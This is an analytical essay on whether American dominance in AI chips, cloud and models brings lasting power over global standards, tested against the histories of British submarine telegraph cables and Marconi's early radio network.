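# Does dominance in AI infrastructure give lasting control over global standards?

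## The claim, its terms and a way to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud companies that rent out their processing power, and the models that developers train on them. American firms hold most of the market in several of these areas. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, the foreign-policy analyst Edward Fishman (2026) puts the share of the AI chip market held by Nvidia, a Californian chip designer, at more than 85 percent, and the combined share of the cloud services market held by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle at over 70 percent.

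Many policymakers believe that a country that dominates AI infrastructure will also write the world's rules for AI, and keep writing them. In the past, submarine telegraph cables, early radio, satellites, the internet and mobile phones each had one or a few owners in a comparable position. Enough years have passed to see which rules those owners wanted, which they got and how long they kept them.

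### The claim in its strongest form

The White House states on its AI website that "[w]hoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and will reap economic and security benefits (*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*). The sentence dates from July 2025. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated a version in *Noteworthy* (2025) that has "military" where the website now has "security". Because of the word "will", the claim is false if a country has the largest ecosystem but fails to set the standards.

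US officials also expect the advantage to last. The diplomacy section of *America's AI Action Plan* describes the United States as the current leader in data centre construction, computing hardware and models, and calls for turning that lead into "an enduring global alliance".

US export policy applies this claim. The stated purpose of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) is to ensure that American AI "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package of chips and servers, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications. It also made the Secretary of State responsible for promoting American standards along with the technology and helping partner countries move towards regulation "conducive to the deployment of American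 AI systems".

The department invited bids in April 2026. In the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), the trade official William Kimmitt looked forward to a global AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". In November the department named the first 33 consortia. The technology reporter Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, wrote that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", and that chosen packages get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. (The department now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI", so the scheme has become the American SI Exports Program.)

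The best case for the claim is roughly that wide use makes a system hard to replace. A ministry that buys an American system trains its engineers on it, commissions software for it and orders parts that fit it. Neighbours who want to share software and staff with that ministry then have a reason to buy the same system. Each new user makes the system more useful to the next, so a rival has to offer something better and also persuade many users to switch together. Specifications that an American company chose for its own convenience become de facto global standards, and they stay in use after rivals have caught up on quality. On this view, the years of rapid building matter more than any later conference because they settle most of the standards before diplomats meet.

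### Infrastructure, standards and chokepoints

Infrastructure means a network or an input that other people need for their own work, such as a telegraph cable, a band of radio frequencies or a data centre full of chips. A country has infrastructure dominance when it or its firms own or control most of a given network or input. Control counts as well as ownership because a government can control a network through its legal authority over the company that runs it. A country's share also depends on what is measured. Nvidia's 85 percent is a share of sales of one kind of chip and does not measure the American share of the world's AI processing power, let alone of AI users.

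A standard is a specification that lets separate systems work together or lets people judge them by the same criteria. Examples in AI are a format that lets one company's AI system call another company's software, and a common test for whether a model will help somebody make a weapon. A formal standard is one that a recognised body or a treaty conference has adopted. A de facto standard prevails because most people already use it, without any formal decision. A de facto standard can later become a formal one. By the 1880s most of the world's shipping used charts that measured longitude from Greenwich, and in 1884 a conference in Washington voted to make Greenwich the prime meridian.

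Rules include laws, treaty duties and the terms of licences and contracts, as well as standards. The executive order lists technologies, standards and governance models together, but a country may well buy American chips and then regulate what runs on them along European lines.

A dominant position does not always give its holder leverage. Fishman reserves "chokepoint" for markets where one country, or a coalition of close allies, has a dominant and concentrated share, the target has no short-term substitute, and the holder can hurt the target badly while hurting itself little. His benchmark for the share is around 90 percent. Traders use the dollar in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, and China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths. The United States is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13 percent of global imports, so a country that lost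 the entire American market could still sell to most of the world economy. Brazil and China both set records for total exports in 2025, the year of the big American tariffs.

Medical masks show that a large share of supply may not give lasting control. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, American shops ran out. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Canada shows that leverage also depends on how much using it hurts the country that holds it. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly sell them elsewhere. But one economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff on Canadian goods would cost each American household about $700, and Washington soon exempted the vast majority of those goods. Rare earths meet every condition. China earned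 about $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30 percent of the supply of neodymium alone would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

### Denying, staying out and writing

Fishman writes about economic warfare, and his conditions show when a threat to cut somebody off is credible. They do not show that the person under threat will adopt the owner's technical specifications, though arguments about AI dominance often make that leap. It helps to distinguish the power to deny or watch other people's use of a network, the power to stay outside other people's rules, and the power to write rules that others follow.

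The political scientists Farrell and Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), give the best-known account of how governments use networks to deny access and to watch others. In their account, a network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. New nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many ties, because users gather where other users are and the operators of central nodes learn from the traffic, which makes those nodes more worth joining. A few hubs end up carrying most of the exchange. Businesses build these hubs for profit and efficiency, but a government with legal authority over them can use them for other purposes.

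Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can read what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also limit or penalise use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides having the hub on its soil, the state needs laws and agencies that can make the hub's operator hand over information or cut somebody off, and it may have the power to do the first but not the second. On their account, the United States, acting with its allies, can do both in financial messaging, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, but can only watch on the internet.

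Neither effect creates a standard. A government that bars a company from a network changes who may use it but not its technical specifications. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, issued a rule against evading its chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely through data centres in third countries. This power to deny access is far-reaching, but in the same announcement BIS (2026) declared itself committed to the global adoption of American technology. Denying access conflicts with that aim, since a customer whom Washington shuts out of the American system has to adopt a different one. Fishman describes the same dispute inside the Trump administration, where one camp wanted tighter chip controls to slow China down and another wanted looser ones to get China "addicted" to American chips, in the words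 of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

A country that can manage without others can stay outside their rules. If it has its own chips, data centres and models, it can decline to sign a treaty on testing models, and the treaty then covers less of the world. Such refusals can keep a subject free of common rules for a long time, as happened with radio broadcasting across borders. But blocking a rule does not get other countries to accept the blocking country's own rules.

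Standard-setting power, the kind meant in the White House sentence, is the ability to make others adopt one's preferred standard when they would have chosen differently. If everybody wanted the same specification anyway, its success is not evidence of anyone's power.

"Lasting" needs the same care, because a standard can outlast its maker's influence. Longitude is still measured from Greenwich, though Britain lost its lead in merchant shipping long ago and has no special say over navigation now. American officials want both their standards and their influence to last, but the survival of an old standard is not evidence that its maker kept any influence.

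### From ownership to rules

Owners of AI infrastructure can shape rules through the equipment already in use, conditions on access, votes and agendas in formal bodies, and expertise.

The installed base, meaning the equipment and users already committed to a system, works without anyone making a decision. Farrell and Newman explain that it holds because a challenger has to show that its approach is better and then coordinate a large number of users to switch. Their example is Facebook, which people are slow to leave unless they know that everyone else is leaving too. The American export programme relies mainly on the installed base, but this settles only what is built into the equipment. A hospital that runs American models on American chips inherits some file formats and programming tools, but not necessarily American views on patient privacy.

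Conditions on access reach further, because the owner can put any terms in the licence that the buyer will accept. On November 23, 2026 the Commerce Department (2026) announced that it would authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal sets requirements for physical and remote access to the chips and for checking who the customers are, and BIS will monitor compliance. Control of a scarce input does produce a rule here, but the rule binds one buyer under one agreement, and much of its force depends on the buyer still wanting the next shipment. The department says earlier deals in the region had similar terms, and if it repeats them often enough, they may begin to work as a standard for the Gulf.

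Votes and agendas matter where a formal body decides. Many treaty organisations give each member state one vote, so a country that owns nine tenths of a network counts the same as a country that owns none of it. A country that owns much of the network can still propose the first draft, supply the chair, or move the question to a body where it has more allies. *America's AI Action Plan* lists "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" separately from exporting American AI, so it evidently does not rely on exports alone to secure influence in those bodies.

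Expertise is harder to trace. The people who build and run a network know what will work, and they are the ones who can write draft standards, supply measurements and answer technical objections. The network's owner usually employs many of them. But engineers take their knowledge with them when they move, and a country can keep expertise after losing its network or acquire it before owning one.

### A bargaining example

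How much control any of these routes gives an owner depends on what the others could do if they refused. Suppose, for example, that an owner and a group of other countries must choose standard A or B for a network they both use. Both sides would rather share a standard than use different ones, but they disagree about which to share. Payoffs are in arbitrary units and stand for whatever each side gains from taking part.

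| | Standard A | Standard B | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 3 | 2 | *x* |
| Others | 2 | 3 | *y* |

Political scientists call this a coordination problem with distributional consequences: both sides gain by agreeing, and the choice of standard decides who gains more. The letters *x* and *y* are the outside options, that is, what each side gets if it refuses to agree and goes its own way. A side refuses any standard that gives it less than its outside option. So the others refuse A once *y* exceeds 2, and the owner refuses B once *x* exceeds 2. (A side whose outside option exceeds 3 refuses both, and there is nothing to negotiate.)

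If *x* is 2.5 and *y* is 1, the owner can do well alone and the others cannot, so the owner refuses B and everyone adopts A. If the two numbers are swapped, everyone adopts B, however much of the network the owner owns. If both outside options are 1, either standard is acceptable to both sides, and the result depends on who moves first or on what people have already installed. If both are 2.3, the others refuse A, the owner refuses B, and standards split.

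After the split, each side has 2.3, for a total of 4.6, compared with 5 under a common standard. The owner could preserve A by giving the other side 0.5 of its 3, leaving both with 2.5. The loans, loan guarantees and equity investments that the Trump administration made available for its priority export packages can be read this way, since they make the American standard worth more to the buyer. Such payments can preserve a common standard only while *x* and *y* add up to less than 5.

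A chokepoint in Fishman's sense is roughly a case where the holder's outside option, *x*, is high and the target's, *y*, is low. *x* is high because the holder can close the market without much harm to itself, and *y* is low because the holder has a near-monopoly and the target has no substitute. In the case of masks, *y* rose within a year, while in the case of Canada the problem was that *x* was too low.

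Equipment already in place adds a switching cost. Suppose the others have built on A, and moving to B would cost them 1.5. That leaves B worth only 1.5 to them, so they stay with A even if the owner can no longer hold them there. The same cost discourages them from going their own way. A standard can therefore outlast the power behind it. When the next standard comes up, no one has built anything yet, so the owner has to bargain again.

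The owner's power therefore erodes as the others' outside option improves, and this can go on for years. With *x* at 2.5, the others accept A when *y* is 0.5 and still accept it when *y* is 1.9, but they refuse at 2.1. Someone who watched only which standard was in force would notice nothing until the others refused. A country that would do badly leaving alone may do quite well if a dozen more leave with it, so *y* can also jump when the others learn to act together.

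Finance has a real case of the slow part. American sanctions on Russia in 2014 led China to launch its own system for clearing payments in renminbi the next year, and according to Fishman it now has roughly 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. He does not think it seriously threatens the dollar, or that Beijing wants it to, but calls it "a kind of insurance policy" that could grow quickly in a crisis. In the terms of the example, China has invested in a higher *y* while still using A. European governments are doing much the same in cloud computing by funding domestic systems and "sovereign clouds" beyond American reach, although Washington has not yet used its firms' dominance there as a weapon.

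In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner gives two further reasons to expect erosion. He argues that leverage is more fragile in sectors open to disruptive innovation, and generally safer where technologies have massive fixed costs. AI has both features, since models go out of date quickly and data centres cost a great deal to build. He also warns that whoever holds a hub puts its central place at risk by overusing it. For example, he thinks China weakened its long-run position when it withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010. That example now looks weak, because by Fishman's figures China still refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. Using a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to improve their outside option, but doing so may take a very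 long time.

Scholars disagree about whether lopsided networks even out over time. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the classic theory of interdependence between states, expected them to do so as new connections filled the gaps. Farrell and Newman reply that the key economic networks have instead become more concentrated around hubs and resist disruption in the short to medium term, though they allow that such networks may change in the longer term. They don't say how many years either period covers, which is central to any claim about lasting control.

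### Five questions for each case

Past networks can supply that number. The same questions apply to each of them, and to AI computing power and AI models as of December 2026.

1. What share did the country or its firms own, and of what? Length of cable, volume of traffic and number of stations can give quite different answers.
2. Which rule did the owner want? The best evidence is what it proposed, or told its delegates, before the decision. Afterwards most parties find something to be pleased with.
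3. Which rule did it get, and would the others have chosen differently?
4. How many years did the rule last, and how many years did the owner keep its say over new rules?
5. What ended its influence? It might be a rival network that raised the others' outside option, a new technology, a war, a lost vote, or the owner's own decision to give the power up.

There are only a handful of cases, and British and American owners figure in most of them, so the answers can't give us a probability, but they can still count against the claim. In its strong form, the claim is that an owner with a large share of a network gets the rule it wants and keeps its influence for as long as the share lasts. It would count heavily against this if an owner with most of a network failed to get its rule, or lost its influence while its share held up. If owners lost their influence only after losing the network, the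 White House sentence would be much more plausible, and the next question would be how long a lead in chips and models is likely to last.

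## Telegraph lines and submarine cables, 1850 to 1914

The electric telegraph was the first network to carry messages between countries faster than a ship or train, and British firms owned most of its submarine cables. The first commercial lines ran over land in the 1840s. In 1851 the Submarine Telegraph Company joined London and Paris by cable. An Atlantic cable laid in 1858 failed after a month, a lasting one followed in 1866, and by the early 1870s cables reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America. Britain kept its lead until after the First World War, so its effects can be studied over about fifty years.

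### Why the cables were British

Makers of submarine cables insulated them with gutta-percha, a gum that salt water does not spoil. It came from trees in Southeast Asia, where Britain's imperial position guaranteed the makers a cheap supply. The historians Müller and Tworek add in *'The telegraph and the bank'* that London had the most knowledgeable engineers, and that until the 1890s factories on the Thames made almost all the world's submarine cable. Many other countries had to import the cable and often the technicians to operate it.

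Submarine cables also required capital, around £2 million each, mostly for copper and gutta-percha, according to Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population*. In 1868 the British government decided to buy the country's inland telegraph companies. The purchase left investors with about £8 million to reinvest, and many chose ocean cables. These cables already had potential customers in Britain, and Hunt points out in *To Rule the Waves* that a trading nation with a scattered empire had both the strongest motives and the best means to build a global cable system.

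Foreign governments helped private cable companies, perhaps without intending to. Few governments wanted another government's cable station on their soil, because it raised questions about jurisdiction and wartime ownership. A private company seemed a neutral intermediary. By 1898, Müller reports, private enterprise had provided almost 90 percent of the world's long-distance lines. Four groups ran most of the business: the Eastern and Associated Telegraph Companies of London, the Danish Great Northern, and two American firms, Western Union and the Commercial Cable Company. Around 1900, the Eastern group owned about a third of all cable mileage.

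### How large the British share was

In 1908 British firms owned 56.2 percent of the world's submarine cable network, American firms 19.5 percent and French firms 9.4 percent, according to the historian Headrick's *Radio Versus Cable*. Ahvenainen, in a history of Far Eastern telegraphs, puts the British share at about 80 percent until the First World War. His figure covers cables that were "British or British-owned", so it probably includes those of companies registered outside Britain. It also covers a longer period, and Britain's rivals built a good deal of cable after 1890. Both figures are below the roughly 90 percent that Fishman uses as his benchmark for a chokepoint.

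Britain's share of the world's cable business was smaller than its share of total cable length, because the busiest cables crossed the North Atlantic and most of that traffic went over lines owned by Western Union and Commercial Cable. In 1911 Western Union leased the last two Atlantic cables that British firms owned.

Britain's military and political control of the cables extended beyond its 56.2 percent share. Many foreign cables landed in Britain or its colonies, where British officials could access the messages. The Eastern group also controlled the Great Northern, the Danish firm that ran the land route across Russia to China, and the American company that owned the Pacific cable. Winseck and Pike (2008) found in *Communication and empire* that the American company had given up three-quarters of its ownership to the Eastern and the Great Northern in return for access to Asian markets.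 The arrangement stayed secret for nearly two decades.

Winseck and Pike think that counting cable miles by the country where a firm is registered can overstate or understate a country's ownership. The Pacific company counted as American, though foreigners owned most of it. Two cable companies in the Atlantic and the Caribbean counted as British and drew British subsidies, though the American Commercial Cable Company owned them. The big firms also fixed prices and divided territory across national lines. These are good reasons not to treat "Britain" as a single owner with a single will, which matters a good deal in the history of the rules. But Winseck and Pike accept that the Eastern group was the linchpin of every cartel outside the North Atlantic, and that this gave Britain hegemony over world communication.

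### A union that Britain did not found

The first international telegraph rules covered land lines and slightly predated Britain's lead in submarine cables. Each country had built its own system, and messages stopped at the frontier. In 1852, at Strasbourg, a French clerk wrote out each telegram from Paris and passed it across a table to a colleague from the German state of Baden, who translated it and sent it on. Prussia, Austria, Bavaria and Saxony formed a telegraph union in 1850, and France and its neighbours formed another in 1855. The two unions then made overlapping treaties. According to the ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements*, a telegram could fall under any of three conventions, depending on its route.

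In 1864 the French government invited every state in Europe except Britain to a conference in Paris. It left Britain out because private companies still ran the telegraphs there. According to *International Telegraph Conference Paris, 1865* (1965), the French foreign minister, Edmond Drouyn de Lhuys, expected England to bring its system into line with whatever the delegates decided. He had some grounds for this, since two British companies had already accepted the rules of the German-led union, and the French-led union took telegrams in English although Britain was not a member.

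Twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention in May 1865. It created the International Telegraph Union (ITU), which became the International Telecommunication Union in the 1930s. The convention and its regulations settled the following points, among others:

- Telegraph offices would use Morse code on international lines and keep agreed opening hours.
- Each state would charge a single rate for the whole of its territory in place of the old system of zones, with exceptions for the distant parts of Russia and Turkey.
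- States would settle their accounts with each other in French francs.
- Private senders could use cipher, except in a few states that were not ready to allow it, and could pay to register a telegram as they would a letter.

Only 11 of the 63 articles were new, according to the ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015), and the rest closely followed earlier continental treaties. The German-led union had also worked out a way to keep rules current, which the ITU still uses. The union put principles into a convention that only diplomats could change, and technical matters into regulations that telegraph officials could revise at regular conferences.

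The rule of one vote per country came up almost by accident. The Swiss delegate, Kern, proposed it after noticing that some states had sent two experts to the drafting committee and others only one, and the conference agreed. An empire could still gain extra votes if its colonies won seats of their own.

Only states that owned or fully controlled their landlines could join the ITU. The 1868 purchase of its landlines made Britain eligible, and it joined in 1871. The United States kept its private companies and stayed out until 1932. So Britain, which had most of the world's submarine cable, entered an organisation whose main rules others had written, and it had one vote, the same as Switzerland.

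This is weaker evidence against the White House claim than it may seem. No lasting cable crossed the Atlantic in May 1865, so Britain did not yet dominate ocean cables. Its diplomats were not in Paris, so they were not overruled there. The continental states could also manage well without Britain, since they needed rules mainly for the traffic they sent each other over land. But the continental rules were already in place when Britain became dominant, and Britain adopted them.

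### The fight over cable rates

The companies cared more about prices than about Morse code. In the summer of 1866 the minimum charge for a message from Britain to New York was £20 for twenty words. By 1869 it was £2 for ten words, and in 1872 the Anglo-American Telegraph Company introduced a plain rate of four shillings a word. According to Müller, only about 3 percent of the world's population could afford to send a telegram around the globe.

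The ITU had little control over these prices. In 1865 its members had promised to impose the convention on private companies only as far as they could, and its statutes did not let it regulate companies directly. From 1871 the cable companies sent advisers to its conferences, where they could speak but not vote. Of the 68 people at the London conference of 1879, 35 were government delegates and 30 came from the cable companies.

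That conference was the reformers' best chance. Two years earlier its designated president, a senior British Post Office official named Patey, had told the companies that he would propose a radical reform. Telegram prices would depend on distance, senders within Europe would pay by the word, and rates would generally fall, including on the ocean cables. He said he could not let the companies' dividends prevent this. Heinrich von Stephan, the head of the German post, was his ally.

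James Anderson, who spoke for the Eastern group, claimed in reply that the member states would lose £579,382 a year in tax revenue. He also pointed out that 30,000 shareholders, who could vote, had put £22 million of British capital into submarine cables. Patey gave way. The conference never voted on his proposed reduction, and he eventually told the companies that he would support an increase on routes outside Europe. The London *Daily News* concluded that the conference had destroyed any hope of cheap international telegraphy.

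The British state, or at least Patey, wanted lower cable rates, while the British owners of the cables wanted to set their own. The owners won, more in London than in the ITU, by persuading the British government that their profits were a national interest.

The second attempt came from Henniker Heaton, an Australian newspaper owner who sat in the British Parliament. In 1885 he represented Tasmania at the ITU's Berlin conference and secured lower rates between Britain and Australia. He then turned from the ITU to the state, repeatedly questioning successive Postmasters General in the Commons and writing essays on how to smash what he called the cable ring. He wanted the British government to buy the companies at their market value and run the cables at the lowest rates that would cover the cost, which he thought would halve prices. Heaton had already won cheap imperial postage in 1898, but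 his cable campaign failed. In 1902 a committee under Arthur Balfour rejected buying the companies. In 1908 Heaton brought about a conference and a well-attended meeting of London merchants and politicians, but neither produced results.

It is hard to judge whether low cable rates would have been profitable. Anderson held that "a high tariff and a few messages" paid better than the reverse. But when a price war in the early 1880s cut the Atlantic rate from three shillings to two, receipts rose considerably, so traffic must have grown by more than half. By contrast, the Pacific cable, which Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand opened in 1902 as a state enterprise, lost between $235,000 and $435,000 a year until 1914. It lowered rates on its route, though by less than Heaton had hoped, and drew less than two-fifths of the traffic its planners had forecast.

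Competition cut prices, which the reformers had failed to do. After a rate war in the 1880s, the Commercial Cable Company and its older rivals settled on 25 cents a word, or about a shilling, and the Atlantic rate stayed there until shortly after the First World War. British ministers could have done more about prices than they did. When Western Union took control of the Anglo-American company in 1912, they approved in return for some say over its rates. Müller leaves open whether governments meant to favour the companies or gave way to lobbying. Either way, the companies' freedom to set prices depended on their home government's consent as well as on their cables.

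### What the cable owners did get written

Ownership clearly helped the British firms avoid price rules. They also obtained a few rules they wanted, including an ITU rule.

Once telegraph companies charged by the word, customers ran words together, borrowed compact ones from foreign languages and bought codebooks in which one term stood for a longer message. W. Andrews, who managed the Indo-European Telegraph Company, complained of terms of twenty or more letters that formed no complete word in any known language. Users and companies both asked the ITU to define a word. Its 1875 St Petersburg conference allowed a word up to fifteen Morse characters within Europe, where states owned most of the lines, but only ten outside it, where companies owned most of them. "Responsibility", which has fourteen letters, therefore counted as one word from London to Vienna and two from London to Bombay.

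The companies had no vote at St Petersburg, but they still obtained a definition that raised their revenue at their customers' expense. This counts as standard-setting power, though on a small matter. Having no vote even helped them, since Andrews could tell customers to blame the ITU. The London conference's extension of charging by the word to traffic within Europe is poor evidence of the companies' power. Cable companies had charged that way since 1872, but Patey had asked for the change himself.

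The firms also made rules by contract. By 1873 the Eastern group had exclusive cable landing rights across South America, for terms of 25 to 60 years. It reserved the link to Europe for itself and shut out rivals who would not join its cartel. Each contract bound only one country, and governments sometimes resisted. In the 1870s the Chinese government made the Great Northern give up the inland telegraphs it had built without proper permission, in return for approval of its sea cables. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Venezuela later expanded their state telegraphs and opened their shores to other cable companies.

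Britain's most lasting standards from the cable age came from expertise. Engineers found faults in a sunken cable by taking electrical measurements from its ends, which required exact and agreed units. In 1861 the physicist William Thomson and the cable engineer Fleeming Jenkin prompted the British Association, a scientific society, to set up a committee on the problem. Hunt describes how the committee devised a connected system of units, with the ohm for resistance, the amp for current and the volt for electromotive force. Jenkin and the physicist James Clerk Maxwell did the experiments that fixed the value of the ohm. In 1881 an international congress in Paris adopted the ohm and the volt, though it took the idea of reproducing the ohm with a column of mercury from a rival German unit.

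Engineers worldwide still use these units. The White House claim fits this episode better than any other in cable history, but only partly. The committee began work five years before a lasting cable crossed the Atlantic, when British firms had difficult cables to build and did not yet own a world network. Naming the ohm also gave Britain no continuing say over electrical standards.

### Censorship in the Boer War and the rival cables

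Cable ownership did give Britain great power over other countries' messages. According to Headrick, Britain first used its power to read, censor or ban foreign telegrams around the world during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, which it fought against two Afrikaner republics in southern Africa.

In February 1900 a Treasury minister, Hanbury, told Parliament the legal basis for Britain's restrictions on telegrams (Hansard, 1900). Under Article 8 of the telegraph convention, any government could suspend international service, wholly or in part, if it told the other members immediately. Britain had used this power to suspend telegrams in code or cipher to and from a long list of territories. All other telegrams to or from those places had to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town. The list included the Boer republics and Britain's own colonies, as well as French Madagascar, German East Africa and Portuguese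 Mozambique.

The censors interfered with political and commercial messages as well as military ones. In February one of them stopped a telegram to a Cape Town newspaper that reported a resolution of a Liberal conference in London, and the sender heard nothing for more than a fortnight. When David Lloyd George asked why, the War Office replied that the military authorities had full discretion (Hansard, 22 March). Limits on coded messages hurt merchants, who used codes as their main way of keeping cable bills down. By late March the government allowed code messages to the Portuguese port of Lourenço Marques but not to British possessions in South Africa, and a member complained that the colonies resented this (Hansard, 26 March). In June ministers still refused to let English firms send cipher to Cape Town (Hansard, 19 June).

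Britain had not written the rule it relied on. Continental agreements of the 1850s already let states block telegrams they thought a threat to public security, and Article 8 gave every ITU member the same right. Switzerland could have invoked it on the same day, but French and German telegrams to Africa did not have to pass through a Swiss cable station. The cables made the right far more useful to Britain than to other members. In Farrell and Newman's terms, Britain used the panopticon and the chokepoint together, but this did not get any foreign government to adopt a British standard.

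France and Germany had been subsidizing some of the lines that Britain now censored. Between 1880 and 1902 they and Portugal gave the Eastern group's African companies about $2.5 million, by Winseck and Pike's figures. Around the turn of the century France and Germany tried to build their own networks. Headrick calls the attempt hopeless, because cables cost too much and British cable ships could cut them in a war.

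Winseck and Pike give a different account, in which the new lines were built and then joined the existing cartels. In 1902 the French state took over a company with a cable to South America, and the company continued to share that market with its British rival at the same rates. A private German company entered the same cartel in 1910. Across the Atlantic, German investors rejected the British government's terms and formed an alliance with the American Commercial Cable Company that let them bypass London. They had formed it by the end of the 1890s, so the Boer War cannot have been the only motive for seeking independence.

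The two accounts disagree about how hostile the great powers were, but neither describes a French or German network that could have replaced the British one by 1914. In terms of the bargaining example, France and Germany had improved their outside option, but not by enough to make Britain bargain. Britain kept its ability to read and cut off other countries' telegrams until the 1920s, when shortwave radio arrived and cables stopped being the main way to send them.

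### Why the technical rules lasted

Tworek and Müller draw two conclusions from cases like these in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a collection on the history of international communications. Governments have agreed on technical standards far more successfully than on what people may send or who may use the network. Technical standards, once agreed, have also lasted, because each new piece of communications infrastructure has to work with what is already there. In the telegraph's first decades, the ITU's members agreed on equipment and its management but not on content or how to treat the network in wartime, and they could not govern the private cables.

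The record up to 1914 mostly supports this, with two qualifications. First, the line between technical and other rules is less clear than it sounds. A ten-character limit on words looks technical, but it determined how much merchants paid, and Tworek and Müller note that calling a standard "technical" can itself be a political act. Second, states did agree on a kind of rule on content that let each of them block what it liked. That rule also lasted, and Britain was still using it in 1900.

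Path dependence may also be only part of the explanation. All the states gained from sharing a code and a unit of account, and none lost much if its own favourite was not chosen. On prices, however, the companies believed that any cut the reformers won for customers would reduce dividends. Governments may have settled the technical questions first because they had the least to lose by agreeing on them. If so, a technical standard that imposed heavy losses on one side would have been no easier to agree on than a cable rate.

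Whose standards lasted also matters for the claim about dominance. Apart from the electrical units, they came mainly from Prussia, Austria, France and their neighbours, although the French owned less than a tenth of the world's submarine cable in 1908.

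## Marconi and the first radio rules, 1900 to 1912

Radio, then called wireless telegraphy, could reach ships at sea, which cables could not. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, took his apparatus to London, patented it, and in 1897 founded the firm that became Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company. British firms already owned most of the world's submarine cables, so other governments were suspicious of the new company. For about ten years it deliberately tried to set the world's standard by making its apparatus the only kind worth having on a ship.

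### A network closed to other makes

Except in emergencies, Marconi stations exchanged messages only with other Marconi stations. In 1901 the company made an agreement with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which ran signal stations on many coasts. The minutes in the ITU's *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903) record that Lloyd's promised to use only Marconi equipment and not to let its stations communicate with ships that carried any other kind. According to *Marconi's Agreement with Lloyds* (1901), in the American trade journal *Marine Review*, the deal put the system on "a secure and enduring footing".

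Shipowners paid for radio mainly to reach the shore. Even a good, cheap set from a rival was of little use if the shore stations answered only Marconi sets. The De Forest company, Marconi's only serious competitor in the United States, leased its ship sets for far less, according to a naval history on earlyradiohistory.us. But its customers could not use Marconi's shore stations.

Most makers sold their apparatus at a fixed price, but Marconi also charged a royalty for fourteen years, as Waterbury (1903), a New York banker and US delegate at Berlin, explained in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*. The closed shore stations protected that income and the company's patent cases. A Marconi official told the New York Times (1904) that the firm "cannot afford to recognize other systems", because doing so would damage those cases.

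An incident in 1902 turned the policy into a diplomatic matter. Prince Henry, the German Emperor's brother, was sailing home from the United States on a steamer with German apparatus. When the ship was off the Isle of Wight, a Marconi station communicated with it at first, then discovered that it carried a rival's set and refused to take a message. According to Waterbury, the Emperor then called an international conference. The American government had a similar quarrel with Marconi. *Wireless Telegraphy*, a 1904 US board report on earlyradiohistory.us, records that the government had let the *New York Herald* keep Marconi-operated radio stations on the Nantucket lightships, but withdrew the privilege when the company refused other ships' messages.

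The company's exact share is hard to state. By the summer of 1907, 139 British and foreign vessels carried Marconi sets (Maritime Archaeology Trust, 2021), but there is no total for other makes. Sir Edward Sassoon, a member of Parliament who defended the company, told the Commons that Britain owned more wireless stations than all other nations together, but Hansard (1907) records no count to support him. In 1903 Waterbury knew of only two companies, Marconi and De Forest, that made apparatus and also ran their own stations.

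Different navies bought radio sets from different makers. The British and Italian navies used Marconi sets, the German navy used sets from Telefunken, a German firm, and the Russian navy bought from a French maker. The US Navy bought six makes for a competitive trial, which the Marconi Company declined to enter. Marconi therefore probably came close to a monopoly of paid messages between ships and shore, but it had no monopoly of naval radio.

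### The contracts with Italy and Britain

Marconi tied Italy to his system by giving it his patents. According to Balbi's *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy*, Marconi offered them free to the Italian armed forces in 1901, and in return the government agreed in 1903 to use only Marconi apparatus for commercial services for fourteen years. A contract of May 1904 confirmed that Italian stations would exchange messages only with Marconi stations.

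Italy valued the arrangement, though Balbi calls it blackmail. When Marconi offered to end the contract in 1905, the postal ministry refused, mainly because it would have lost the free patents. Letters from his managing director suggest that the company had counted on a refusal. Luigi Solari, the naval officer who argued Marconi's case for Italy at Berlin in 1903, was receiving money from the company by then.

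Britain was less tightly bound. Until 1904 its Post Office had no power over radio messages beyond territorial waters, and companies could set up stations without accepting any conditions. Parliament then required licences, and in August 1904 the Post Office and the Marconi company agreed on terms. To get its licence, the company agreed in clause 10 to give up its policy of refusing to exchange messages with other systems, at its stations in the United Kingdom and on British ships, if Britain joined an international convention.

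### Berlin, 1903

Nine governments sent delegates to Berlin in August 1903. Germany proposed that coast stations should handle ships' telegrams whatever apparatus the ship carried, and that states should license only companies that accepted this duty. It also wanted to exclude firms that, in countries outside the agreement, refused messages from other makes of apparatus. Sydow, the German official who presided, said that Germany aimed to prevent a monopoly and to stop stations from interfering with one another.

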